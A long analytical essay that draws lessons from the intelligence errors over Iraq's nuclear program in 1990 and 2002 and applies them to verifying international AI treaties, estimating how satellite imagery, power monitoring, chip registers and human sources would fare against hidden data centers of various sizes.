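In 1990 the analysts' list of possible enrichment methods left out the one Iraq was using. In 2002 analysts already had the correct explanation for the aluminum tubes among their possibilities, since the CIA had acknowledged in June 2001 that the tubes could be rocket bodies. Adding possibilities would have corrected the first error but not the second, when analysts badly weighed two possibilities they already knew about.

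Before 1991, nobody is known to have asked the calutron veterans what an electromagnetic plant would look like. In 2001, by contrast, specialists with the relevant expertise studied the tubes and reached the correct answer within a month, but the majority did not accept it.

American officials who expected centrifuges mistook goods with other uses for centrifuge equipment, first with the vacuum pumps they blocked in 1990 and again with the aluminum tubes. In 2002 the CIA stressed that every agency agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. That was true, but it established very little, because the strength of the evidence depended on how likely a centrifuge program and a rocket program each were to order these particular tubes. A factory making the Nasser 81 rocket would order exactly this alloy in exactly these dimensions, whereas a centrifuge designer would have had to arrive at the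 same dimensions by coincidence and then accept a poor rotor. The order was therefore strong evidence for rockets.

### When a hypothesis becomes a presumption

The commission thought it reasonable, given Iraq's history, for analysts to suspect that the country was rebuilding its program. But this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption," and analysts wanted proof that Iraq did not have a program. They dismissed Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, then counted the supposed deception as further evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges.

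One way to tell a hypothesis from a presumption is to ask, before looking, what finding would make it less likely. Probability theory requires an answer. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The current probability of a hypothesis is an average of its probability after seeing a piece of evidence and its probability after not seeing it, so those two can't both be higher than the current value. If Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets made it more likely that they were for centrifuges, then not making that claim would have had to make it less likely. The CIA seems very unlikely to have drawn that conclusion.

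The same rule applies to missing evidence. If a secret program has a 50% chance of existing and would escape detection 80% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 44%. Better concealment makes the drop smaller, but finding nothing cannot make a program more likely. Analysts in 1990 gave missing evidence too much weight, and those in 2002 sometimes treated it as a sign that a program existed.

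The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source would have changed their minds. But after 1998 the CIA had no sources of its own in Iraq dedicated to the weapons programs. When several people reported before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, intelligence officers tended to treat it as disinformation. Comparing the tubes with the Medusa specifications would have been a far more practical test.

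### Whether it was prudent to assume the worst

Analysts could reply that the experience of 1991 justified leaning toward the worst case, because Iraq had deceived inspectors for years and a missed bomb program could do far more harm than a false alarm. By the autumn of 2002 they knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, and they told the commission that this had influenced their approach.

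The NIE did not state this. In its paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, by contrast, the CIA openly described its approach as aggressive. British assessments had a similar fault. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, part of the Iraq Inquiry's report, an earlier official review had found signs that British estimates of Iraq's capabilities were over-cautious or assumed the worst, and that this was not always stated.

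Caution is a good reason to act on a small probability, but not to overstate it. Seizing the tubes risked little and was justified even if the chance of a centrifuge program was only a few percent, especially since the UN ban applied whatever the tubes were for. An invasion needed much stronger evidence. Officials have to set a different threshold for each response, as they would in a search for hidden data centers. To apply those thresholds, they need analysts' actual estimate of the probability. If analysts have raised the estimate to be safe, officials who add their own margin count the same caution twice.

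The agencies' worst-case assumptions also focused narrowly on centrifuges. The suspicious purchases listed in the NIE were all items a centrifuge program could use, although the surprise of 1991 had been electromagnetic enrichment. The agencies had less reason to rely on assumptions once inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and could visit the rocket factory, interview its engineers and test the old tubes. The tests showed that the tubes were made of the alloy Iraq had declared. The US government learned this result in February 2003, a month before the invasion, but the CIA did not change its position.

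## How analysts would look for undeclared AI data centers, and what they assume

Under an agreement to limit AI development, governments could miss a hidden facility, as they did before 1991, or mistake an innocent one for a violation, as they did with the tubes in 2002.

Analysts would look for data centers full of AI compute, the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) points out that the other ingredients of AI progress, algorithms and data, are harder to track. Many proposals therefore limit or monitor the chips, often measuring computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

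### Why checking declared sites is not enough

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Inspectors could use site visits, cameras and power meters to check how the owners used them. But inspectors would start with the clusters governments had declared, much as the IAEA in Iraq worked from a list of declared reactors and fuel.

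Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, sending all new chips to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. They reviewed eight proposals and found that these focus mostly on the first task. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

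Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise treat the absence of undeclared clusters as a separate claim to verify. They reason that a government planning to cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected, so an inspection system is only about as strong as its weakest part. Perfect monitoring of declared data centers would achieve little if the government could train a model at an undeclared one.

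In a 2023 study, Baker cites Iraq, which worked on a bomb in buildings next to declared ones. He blames 1970s negotiators for relying on "fragile assumptions," including the belief that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret facilities. For AI, he recommends setting up a limited inspection system early, with powers that governments can expand quickly when they have the political will. The comparisons below between Tarmiya and particular search methods do not appear in Baker's study or the other proposals.

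### Satellite and infrared images

Satellite analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data center needs rows of fans, chillers or cooling towers to remove it. Epoch AI, a research group that surveys data centers, models a site's power from the number and diameter of the fans and the size of each cooling unit. The estimate also depends on fan speed, which can change it up to twofold, according to TechSpot.

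To estimate a site's computing power from its electrical power, analysts must also know or assume which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an estimate for one site in Nebraska, gives 237 megawatts for 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. For the third quarter of 2028, Epoch projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. Each megawatt would then support 2.7 times as much computing, so an analyst who estimated the electrical power correctly but assumed the wrong chips could badly misjudge the site's computing power.

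These surveys have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that its database launched in late 2025 with 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

That is strong evidence that outsiders can measure a large data center once they know where it is, but much weaker evidence that they could find a secret one. Epoch learns of sites from company announcements, news stories, social media posts and existing databases, and then studies images, permits and company documents. The owner of an undeclared data center would not announce it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images only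 as one tool among several for checking future agreements.

Analysts searching without a lead must distinguish data centers from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can do this reliably for data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

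The change comes from how data centers are cooled. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt AI data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so an array of towers beside a building that small would look odd. A 1-megawatt data center would more likely use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A 0.1-megawatt data center would fit into a 12-meter container, with outdoor units like those on many shops and offices.

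The 10-megawatt limit is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single analysis, and the operators of the sites in that analysis were not trying to hide them. False alarms also matter more in a real search than in a test. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads to check.

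This method assumes that a data center is large and has outdoor cooling equipment that looks unusual for the building. A similar assumption about electrical equipment would have failed at Tarmiya, where the main transformers were indoors.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared images particularly promising because the heat from chips is difficult to mask. But chips produce heat only when they are running, so infrared images would show little at a finished building that has no chips yet, just as they would have shown little at Ash Sharqat.

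### Power monitoring

Investigators could also look for buildings that draw a large and nearly constant electrical load, as data centers do. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, somewhat less than the installed supply at Tarmiya. The smaller sizes in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who round to 1 kilowatt per chip. The site counts are a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim and cover all data centers, not just those for AI.

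| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Data centers worldwide above that power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | No estimate |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between the counts for 10 MW and 0.1 MW |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts are probably too low, because Pilz and Heim lacked data on many Chinese sites and on many data centers that companies run for themselves. The industry has also grown since 2023. Even so, investigators could check a few hundred or a few thousand sites above 10 megawatts one by one.

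Analysts who search for undeclared AI data centers by their steady power use would have to account for other industries. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A steady load of 10 megawatts is therefore a reason to look at a site, but it does not show that the site is an AI data center.

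At 0.1 megawatts, power use alone is no longer enough to identify a data center. A supermarket with large refrigerators can draw that much around the clock, and such a load would not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States. Suppose that one of a million similar customers is hiding AI chips, and that some pattern in the electricity records is 100 times as common among data centers as among the rest. A customer who shows the pattern still has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being the one hiding chips. More precise meters would not help much, because so many innocent customers use electricity in the same way.

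Most of these figures also assume that the chips sit in one place. Developers can train a model across several data centers, and Google has already done so. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000 chips. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes, and would be smaller than the sites on which Clymer's classifier worked. They do not know how well such training will work at large scale, but they argue that a government determined to cheat could afford it even if it cost 30% more than training at a single site.

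Power monitoring also assumes that the electricity comes through a grid whose records investigators can see. According to an appendix to the draft treaty, buried lines are unlikely to supply a large data center. Iraq buried the lines to Tarmiya, which was designed to draw about as much power as 100,000 H100s. Most companies are still unlikely to bury their lines, because doing so costs more and they have no reason to hide their power supply. But the owners of an undeclared site would have a reason, so they may choose differently.

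### The gas turbines in Memphis

Grid records can mislead analysts about the size of an AI data center. In the summer of 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data center called Colossus in an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* gives its capacity as 150 megawatts and its original grid connection as only 8. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100 chip, 8 megawatts would run about 6,000 chips and 150 megawatts about 115,000. An analyst who relied on the grid connection would have underestimated the site's capacity by a factor of almost 20.

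xAI made up the difference with gas turbines, which it installed without air permits. In January 2025 it applied for permits for 15 turbines that it described as permanent, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. In March the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group opposed to the project, obtained aerial photographs showing 35. Local officials said that only 15 were in use. Willison (2025), citing the *Guardian*, attributes this claim to the mayor of Memphis. The center then commissioned a flight with a thermal camera in April, and the images showed heat coming from 33 of the 35.

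The available accounts attribute the disproved statement to local officials, not to xAI. The correction is well supported. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) had an interest in finding as many working turbines as possible, but the images are hard to explain any other way. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's business association and a supporter of the project, also confirmed the turbines' purpose. It said in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) that they had powered the chips until the site received 150 megawatts from the grid.

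The thermal images were so useful because everyone already knew where the turbines were and disagreed only about how many were running. At Tarmiya, outsiders would first have had to pick out the site and suspect it of enrichment. The capacity of a grid connection can also lead analysts to underestimate or overestimate a site's power use. Colossus used far more power than its first connection could supply, while Tarmiya in 1990 used less than a tenth of what its equipment could deliver.

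Finding the turbines did not determine how anyone would respond to them. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* reports that xAI later built another gas plant, with a capacity of nearly 500 megawatts, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Journalists filmed it with a thermal drone in late January 2026. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* reports that turbines without permits were running there nearly two weeks after the Environmental Protection Agency repeated that they needed permits in advance.

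### Tracking chips and other equipment

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for data centers. They doubt that investigators can reliably find every site that matters, and most data centers do not contain AI chips. The chips also come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors inside them, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. The Dutch company ASML supplies all the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

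With a register of chips, inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a government has secretly removed M of the N chips on the register. One random check then finds a chip in its proper place with probability 1 − M/N, and n checks all miss the removal with probability (1 − M/N)ⁿ. For a probability p of catching it, inspectors need

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

checks. Baker uses a version of this formula to estimate the cost of inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of advanced AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million. If 100,000 of them had gone missing from a complete register, about 460 random checks would give a 90% chance of noticing. For 10,000 missing chips, inspectors would need about 4,650 checks. That is a much gentler decline than for satellite images, which may fail altogether below a certain size.

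Like the IAEA's accounts in Iraq, the calculation covers only declared items, so a chip that never entered the register could not show up as missing. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory, but the 20.2 million already sold are harder to register. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, though that does not always reveal where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it depends on their guess about records that nobody has yet examined.

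Customs records could help fill the gap. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for chip imports that far exceed what a region's declared data centers need. They note that a country could avoid this check by making its own chips or using older ones. Tracking imports therefore works best if violators want recent chips from known factories. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis has a similar limit because it leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

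An AI chip is easy to recognize, whereas most of what Iraq bought for its separators in the 1980s had many other uses. But a narrow supply chain helps only if someone examines it, and nobody examined Iraq's copper orders from a single Finnish firm. Chip sales now attract intense attention, so the same failure is less likely with AI chips than with transformers, chillers and generators. Baker suggests monitoring purchases of equipment for building and running data centers, but much of that equipment is as ordinary as the iron Iraq used in its separators.

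### Human sources

Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking an agreement. Three depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and the work of intelligence agencies. The researchers treat satellite images only as a supplement. Governments could start using human sources almost at once, while many technical methods need years of development.

The history of nuclear inspections supports this emphasis. Baker's earlier study looks at the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency began investigating mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had unusual powers the Security Council granted after the war. Baker found no case in which the IAEA's ordinary procedures were the main reason for an investigation.

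Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and a reason to do so. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. A government hiding a data center could stop its staff from contacting anyone abroad, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews.

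Human sources work best when a project involves many people and some of them are willing to talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programs would be, because that depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. Iraq's program employed thousands of people, yet no outsider is known to have learned about the separators from any of them until an engineer fled in 1991. Small data centers would be even harder to find this way because they need few staff.

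Even so, human sources can describe a method that analysts never considered, whereas analysts studying images or customs records have to decide in advance what to look for. The Iraqi defector named electromagnetic enrichment when the inspectors were still trying to trace centrifuges. Interviewers can lose this advantage by asking only about the kind of site they expect. They would do better to ask people what they built, how much power it used and what seemed strange about it.

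### Data centers under the sea

Some researchers have begun to examine unlikely ways to hide AI compute. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a government could train a leading model on the seabed, using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Existing underwater data centers are small. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts and contained no AI chips.

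Teague and colleagues estimate that the full cluster would need about 150 megawatts. They find that existing undersea cables could deliver this and that seawater would make cooling easier than on land. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians often have to fix such faults by hand, for example by reseating a connector or cleaning an optical fiber, which is hard to do inside a sealed container on the seabed.

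Microsoft's experience is only a partial answer to this. The servers in its underwater container failed at about one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land, probably because the container was filled with dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to bump the equipment. But optical connections, which cause many of the problems in AI clusters, would not benefit in the same way.

The study concludes that only a wealthy state could build such a site, at great cost and with long delays, and that it would make sense only if the state cared more about secrecy than efficiency. It also concludes that this would be much harder than hiding a data center on land. Outsiders would be most likely to detect the site during construction and maintenance. Relatively few shipyards could build the containers, and only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, some of which cannot handle the heavy power cables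 a large site needs. The site would be much harder to find once it was running undisturbed.

Many of the numbers are rough, and some come from companies promoting their own products. The approach is still a good model because Teague and colleagues judge an inefficient method by whether it would suit someone with a strong reason to hide. Analysts who dismissed calutrons as obsolete did not ask that question about Iraq. Teague and colleagues also avoid the mistake of 2002 by not treating a possible route as a probable one. They recommend that intelligence agencies follow the technology and study how to detect it, which would cost little even if nobody ever builds such a site.

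But their conclusion applies to a training run of one size. A smaller cluster would break down less often and need less power, so a route that looks impractical for 100,000 H100s might be worth reconsidering if a dangerous model needed only a fraction of that number.

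## Testing a search against older chips and smaller training runs

A developer trying to avoid detection has simpler options than the seabed, such as training on older chips that the leading AI companies no longer want. This is the closest AI counterpart to the calutron, because the developer accepts worse equipment so that it can buy where fewer people are looking.

### One training run on two generations of chip

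Suppose the developer plans a training run of 10²⁶ operations, each one an addition or multiplication. The run needs

N = C / (R × u × t)

chips, where C is the total number of operations, R is the peak speed of one chip, u is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. The table assumes 180 days and a utilization of 40%. It compares Nvidia's H100 with the A100, which the company introduced two years earlier.

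| | H100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Year introduced | 2022 | 2020 |
| Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, operations per second | 989 trillion | 312 trillion |
| Maximum power of an eight-chip server | 10.2 kW | 6.5 kW |
| Chips for the run | 16,000 | 52,000 |
| Server power | 21 MW | 42 MW |

Cooling would add to both power figures, but the A100 site would still need only about a quarter of the supply Iraq installed at Tarmiya.

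A100s take twice as much electricity as H100s, a small difference compared with EMIS, which takes roughly a thousand times as much as early centrifuges. Over 180 days, the older chips would use about 90 gigawatt-hours more, which would cost about $7 million at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The extra electricity cost would probably not deter a developer with a strong reason to hide.

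Breakdowns are a bigger problem. If A100s fail as often as the H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3, a cluster of 52,000 A100s would stop about once an hour, and one of 16,000 H100s about once every three hours. If each stop lasts ten minutes, the A100 cluster would lose around four hours a day and the H100 cluster a little over one, so the developer would need closer to 60,000 A100s to finish on time. Breakdowns were a much worse problem for Iraq's separators.

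As with Iraq's choice of EMIS, using the older chips would make the site easier to find by its power use but harder to find by its purchases. An analyst looking for buildings with a heavy, steady load is more likely to notice 42 megawatts than 21, but one tracking sales of the latest chips would see nothing.

Newer chips have the opposite effect. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for a Google site in Nebraska in 2028, the same run would draw about 7 megawatts, less than the 10 megawatts at which satellite searches start to become unreliable. A developer with older chips could also get down to 10 megawatts by using fewer of them for longer, but the run would take about 25 months on A100s, or a year on H100s.

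Either site would use only a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, and 16,000 is less than 0.1% of that. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the chips they count to China. If those are also H100-equivalents, they could support almost 70 such runs at once. The million or so chips that they think investigators could not trace would be enough for about 60.

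A complete register would help more against the developer with old chips, who has to hide three times as many. With 20.2 million chips on the register, inspectors would need about 2,900 random checks for a 90% chance of noticing that 16,000 were missing, but only about 900 if 52,000 were missing. However, older chips are the most likely to have changed hands before anyone started a register.

### How large a site each limit implies

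Governments and researchers have proposed very different limits on training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list two treaty proposals that would ban runs above 10²⁷ operations, one that would ban them above 10²⁵, and the draft by Scher and colleagues, which sets the ban at 10²⁴. California and New York have laws that put safety obligations on developers of models above 10²⁶. On the same assumptions as before, the limits correspond to these sites:

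| Operations | Where the limit appears | H100s | Power | A100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | Two treaty proposals | 163,000 | 207 MW | 515,000 | 419 MW |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York laws | 16,000 | 21 MW | 52,000 | 42 MW |
| 10²⁵ | One treaty proposal | 1,600 | 2.1 MW | 5,200 | 4.2 MW |
| 10²⁴ | Draft by Scher and colleagues | 160 | 0.2 MW | 520 | 0.4 MW |

Satellites could probably find a site built for the first limit, and might find one built for the second. A site built for 10²⁵ would look like a hospital or a hotel from above, whichever chip it used. If negotiators choose a lower limit to be safe, they will therefore be able to enforce it only by tracking chips or talking to people.

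The draft treaty sets an even lower limit, 10²³ operations, for further training of an existing model. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in 180 days. They fit into two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, so no search for suspicious buildings would find them.

### Errors in outside estimates

To decide how large a site to look for, analysts need to know how much computing a leading model takes. Developers usually keep the figure secret, and outsiders have guessed too high more than once. Willison (2025) includes an early correction from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted about Claude Sonnet 3.7. The company said the model was not in the 10²⁶ class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

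On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He said it was about a hundred times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

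Someone guided by Sacks's figure would look for a site of about 200 megawatts, but Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models on H100s drawing about 20 megawatts. Kaplan's statement allows for exceptions, which may well include the company's largest models, but a search that covered only those exceptions would be inadequate.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov halved an earlier estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Nesov had to change several assumptions together, including model size, the amount of text per parameter and the number format used in training, to make the new figure fit what Anthropic probably earns from serving the models. Other combinations might also have fitted. An outside estimate of this kind can easily be wrong by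 a factor of two, which is the difference between an H100 site and an A100 site.

The number format also matters for the limits. H100s do 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit speed, so 10²⁶ operations in that format would take about 8,000 H100s and 10 megawatts. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so it would not get this speedup. A treaty that counted operations without naming the format would allow some developers twice as many operations as others on the same number of chips.

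Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, You similarly says that companies use a lot of compute to find out which training recipes work best.

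A hidden developer would therefore need much more than the 16,000 chips for the final run if it had to discover new methods, but not if it could copy published ones, as Iraq largely could with calutrons.

### How efficiency gains shrink the target

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then modeled capability as

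capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the number of training operations, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. If b rises by that much, F can fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, without any loss of capability.

At that rate of sixfold gains per year, a developer who wanted the same capability as the 42-megawatt A100 site would need less than 10 megawatts after about ten months, 7 after one year, 1.2 after two and 0.2 after three. Exporting governments took three years after the discovery of Iraq's separators to add a section on EMIS to the nuclear trigger lists. Over the same length of time, the power needed would fall by a factor of 216.

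The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could measure k on only three families of Meta's Llama models, and they distrust the result for one of them. Their range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year, so after one year the developer might need from 42 megawatts to less than one. When they looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was a ninefold gain a year.

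They also assumed that efficiency gains are the same for small and large runs, because they lacked the data to test this. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that many improvements help little or even do harm at small scales, and become useful only as runs grow. He illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique saves about 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If he is right, the third year's drop to 0.2 megawatts is much less believable than the first year's drop to 7 megawatts.

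Another reason for caution, from Nesov's reply to backslashN, is that the danger depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, not on how much an average model takes. Suppose Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods found since then are three times as efficient. A hidden developer with those methods would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. On H100s, that would require a 21-megawatt site, which a search has some chance of finding.

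But the delay lasts only as long as the methods stay secret. According to backslashN, a proposal called Plan A would make progress in algorithms public, on the reasoning that monitors would cover every cluster large enough to exploit it. Each published improvement reduces how large a cluster has to be. The plan is safe only if monitoring extends to smaller clusters faster than the improvements make those clusters large enough, and by Anthropic's figures, the required size starts lower than many people had assumed.

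### Dividing the run among several sites

The developer could also divide the A100s among sites of 5,000 chips, the size in Scher and Thiergart's example of a covert run. If coordinating over long distances raised the number of chips required by 30%, the run would need 14 such sites, each drawing about 4 megawatts.

More sites also give investigators more chances to find one. If they have a probability p of finding each site, independently of the others, they find at least one of the 14 with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁴. A search that would find a single large site 90% of the time does about as well against 14 small ones if p is 15%, and better if p is higher. Clymer's image classifier missed all four data centers of less than 10 megawatts, but a classifier that finds 15% of such sites would also miss all four about half the time. So nobody yet knows whether dividing the run would help the developer.

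Discovering one site might also expose the rest, as Tarmiya exposed its twin at Ash Sharqat. A developer who ordered 14 identical sets of chillers and transformers would take the same risk.

For declared data centers, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast internal links and a slow external link that could carry the model's answers but not the updates that chips exchange during training. Owners could then keep serving customers, and inspectors would have less reason to worry that many small sites were secretly working together. The limit would not affect undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that training methods that need less communication will make any threshold harder to maintain, because developers could then use scattered hardware and even consumer graphics cards.

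### What a wider search costs

Analysts could respond by looking for old chips as well as new ones and for small sites as well as large ones, but this would produce more false alarms. All numbers in the following example are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow.

Suppose two of 1,000 candidate sites hide AI chips, and a test, such as checking for an unusually steady power load, flags 90% of hidden sites and 5% of innocent ones. On average, it flags 1.8 of the two hidden sites and 50 of the 998 others, so only about one flag in 29 is right, even though the test sounds accurate. That is still far better than the one in 500 the analysts started with, and inspectors visiting one site a week could check all 52 flagged sites in a year.

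A second test with the same error rates changes the result a great deal, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first one's:

| Sites flagged | Hidden sites found, of 2 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By one test | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| By both tests | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% |
| By either test | 2.0 | 97 | 2% |

Inspectors who wait for both tests have about four sites to visit instead of 52, but the chance of flagging both hidden sites falls from 81% to 66%.

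Independent tests are hard to find. A steady power load and a hot roof provide nearly the same information, since a cryptocurrency mine or a cold store produces both. If half the innocent sites flagged by the first test are also flagged by the second, 25 false alarms remain instead of 2.5. Purchase records or a tip from an employee would complement power data better, because their errors have different causes.

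A second test can also rest on a mistaken expectation. Suppose it looks for purchases of recent AI chips and detects only 30% of developers who use old ones. Analysts who insist on both signs would then find, on average, 0.5 of the two hidden sites, far fewer than with the power test alone. In Iraq, anyone who required both a large power supply and centrifuge parts would have cleared Tarmiya. It is safer to use the second test to decide which sites to visit first, and to keep the others on the list.

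Extending the search to smaller sites produces more false alarms. With 30,000 candidates, near the top of the published range for data centers above 0.1 megawatts, the first test alone would produce 1,500. Two independent tests would leave 75 and three would leave about four, but the chance that all three flag both hidden sites is only 53%. These figures are optimistic because the tests work less well on small sites than on large ones.

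With only one flag in 29 correct, a flag can justify a routine visit to a company but not an accusation against its government.

### Where old chips are unlike calutrons

Iraq could make most of a separator in its own workshops from uncontrolled materials, but nobody can make an A100 that way. Koopmanschap and Barten write that secret factories cannot currently produce leading AI chips, because chip factories are too large and complex, and that this will probably remain true for some years. They add that even if simpler chips became good enough, the factory making them would be easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

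This advantage is smaller for old designs than for new ones. TSMC made the A100 without the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML supplies, and China's SMIC has since made AI processors of that generation for Huawei. A country with such a factory would not have to smuggle anything, but its chips would still come from one or two very large, well-known plants, where inspectors could count the output. Iraq had no comparable plant where anyone could have counted its separators.

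Older chips might still escape attention. Scher and Thiergart expect that an agreement would name only certain chips as AI chips. A developer could buy chips just below any cutoff, as Iraq did when it chose graphite slightly short of nuclear grade.

In other ways a hidden data center would be harder to find than Tarmiya was. Iraq spent years developing its separators and left traces along the way. The A100 is a finished product that thousands of engineers know how to use, so a developer could skip that stage and avoid leaving those traces. A uranium plant also has to run for years to be useful. The training run in this example takes six months, and afterward the developer could copy the model, switch off the site and move the chips.
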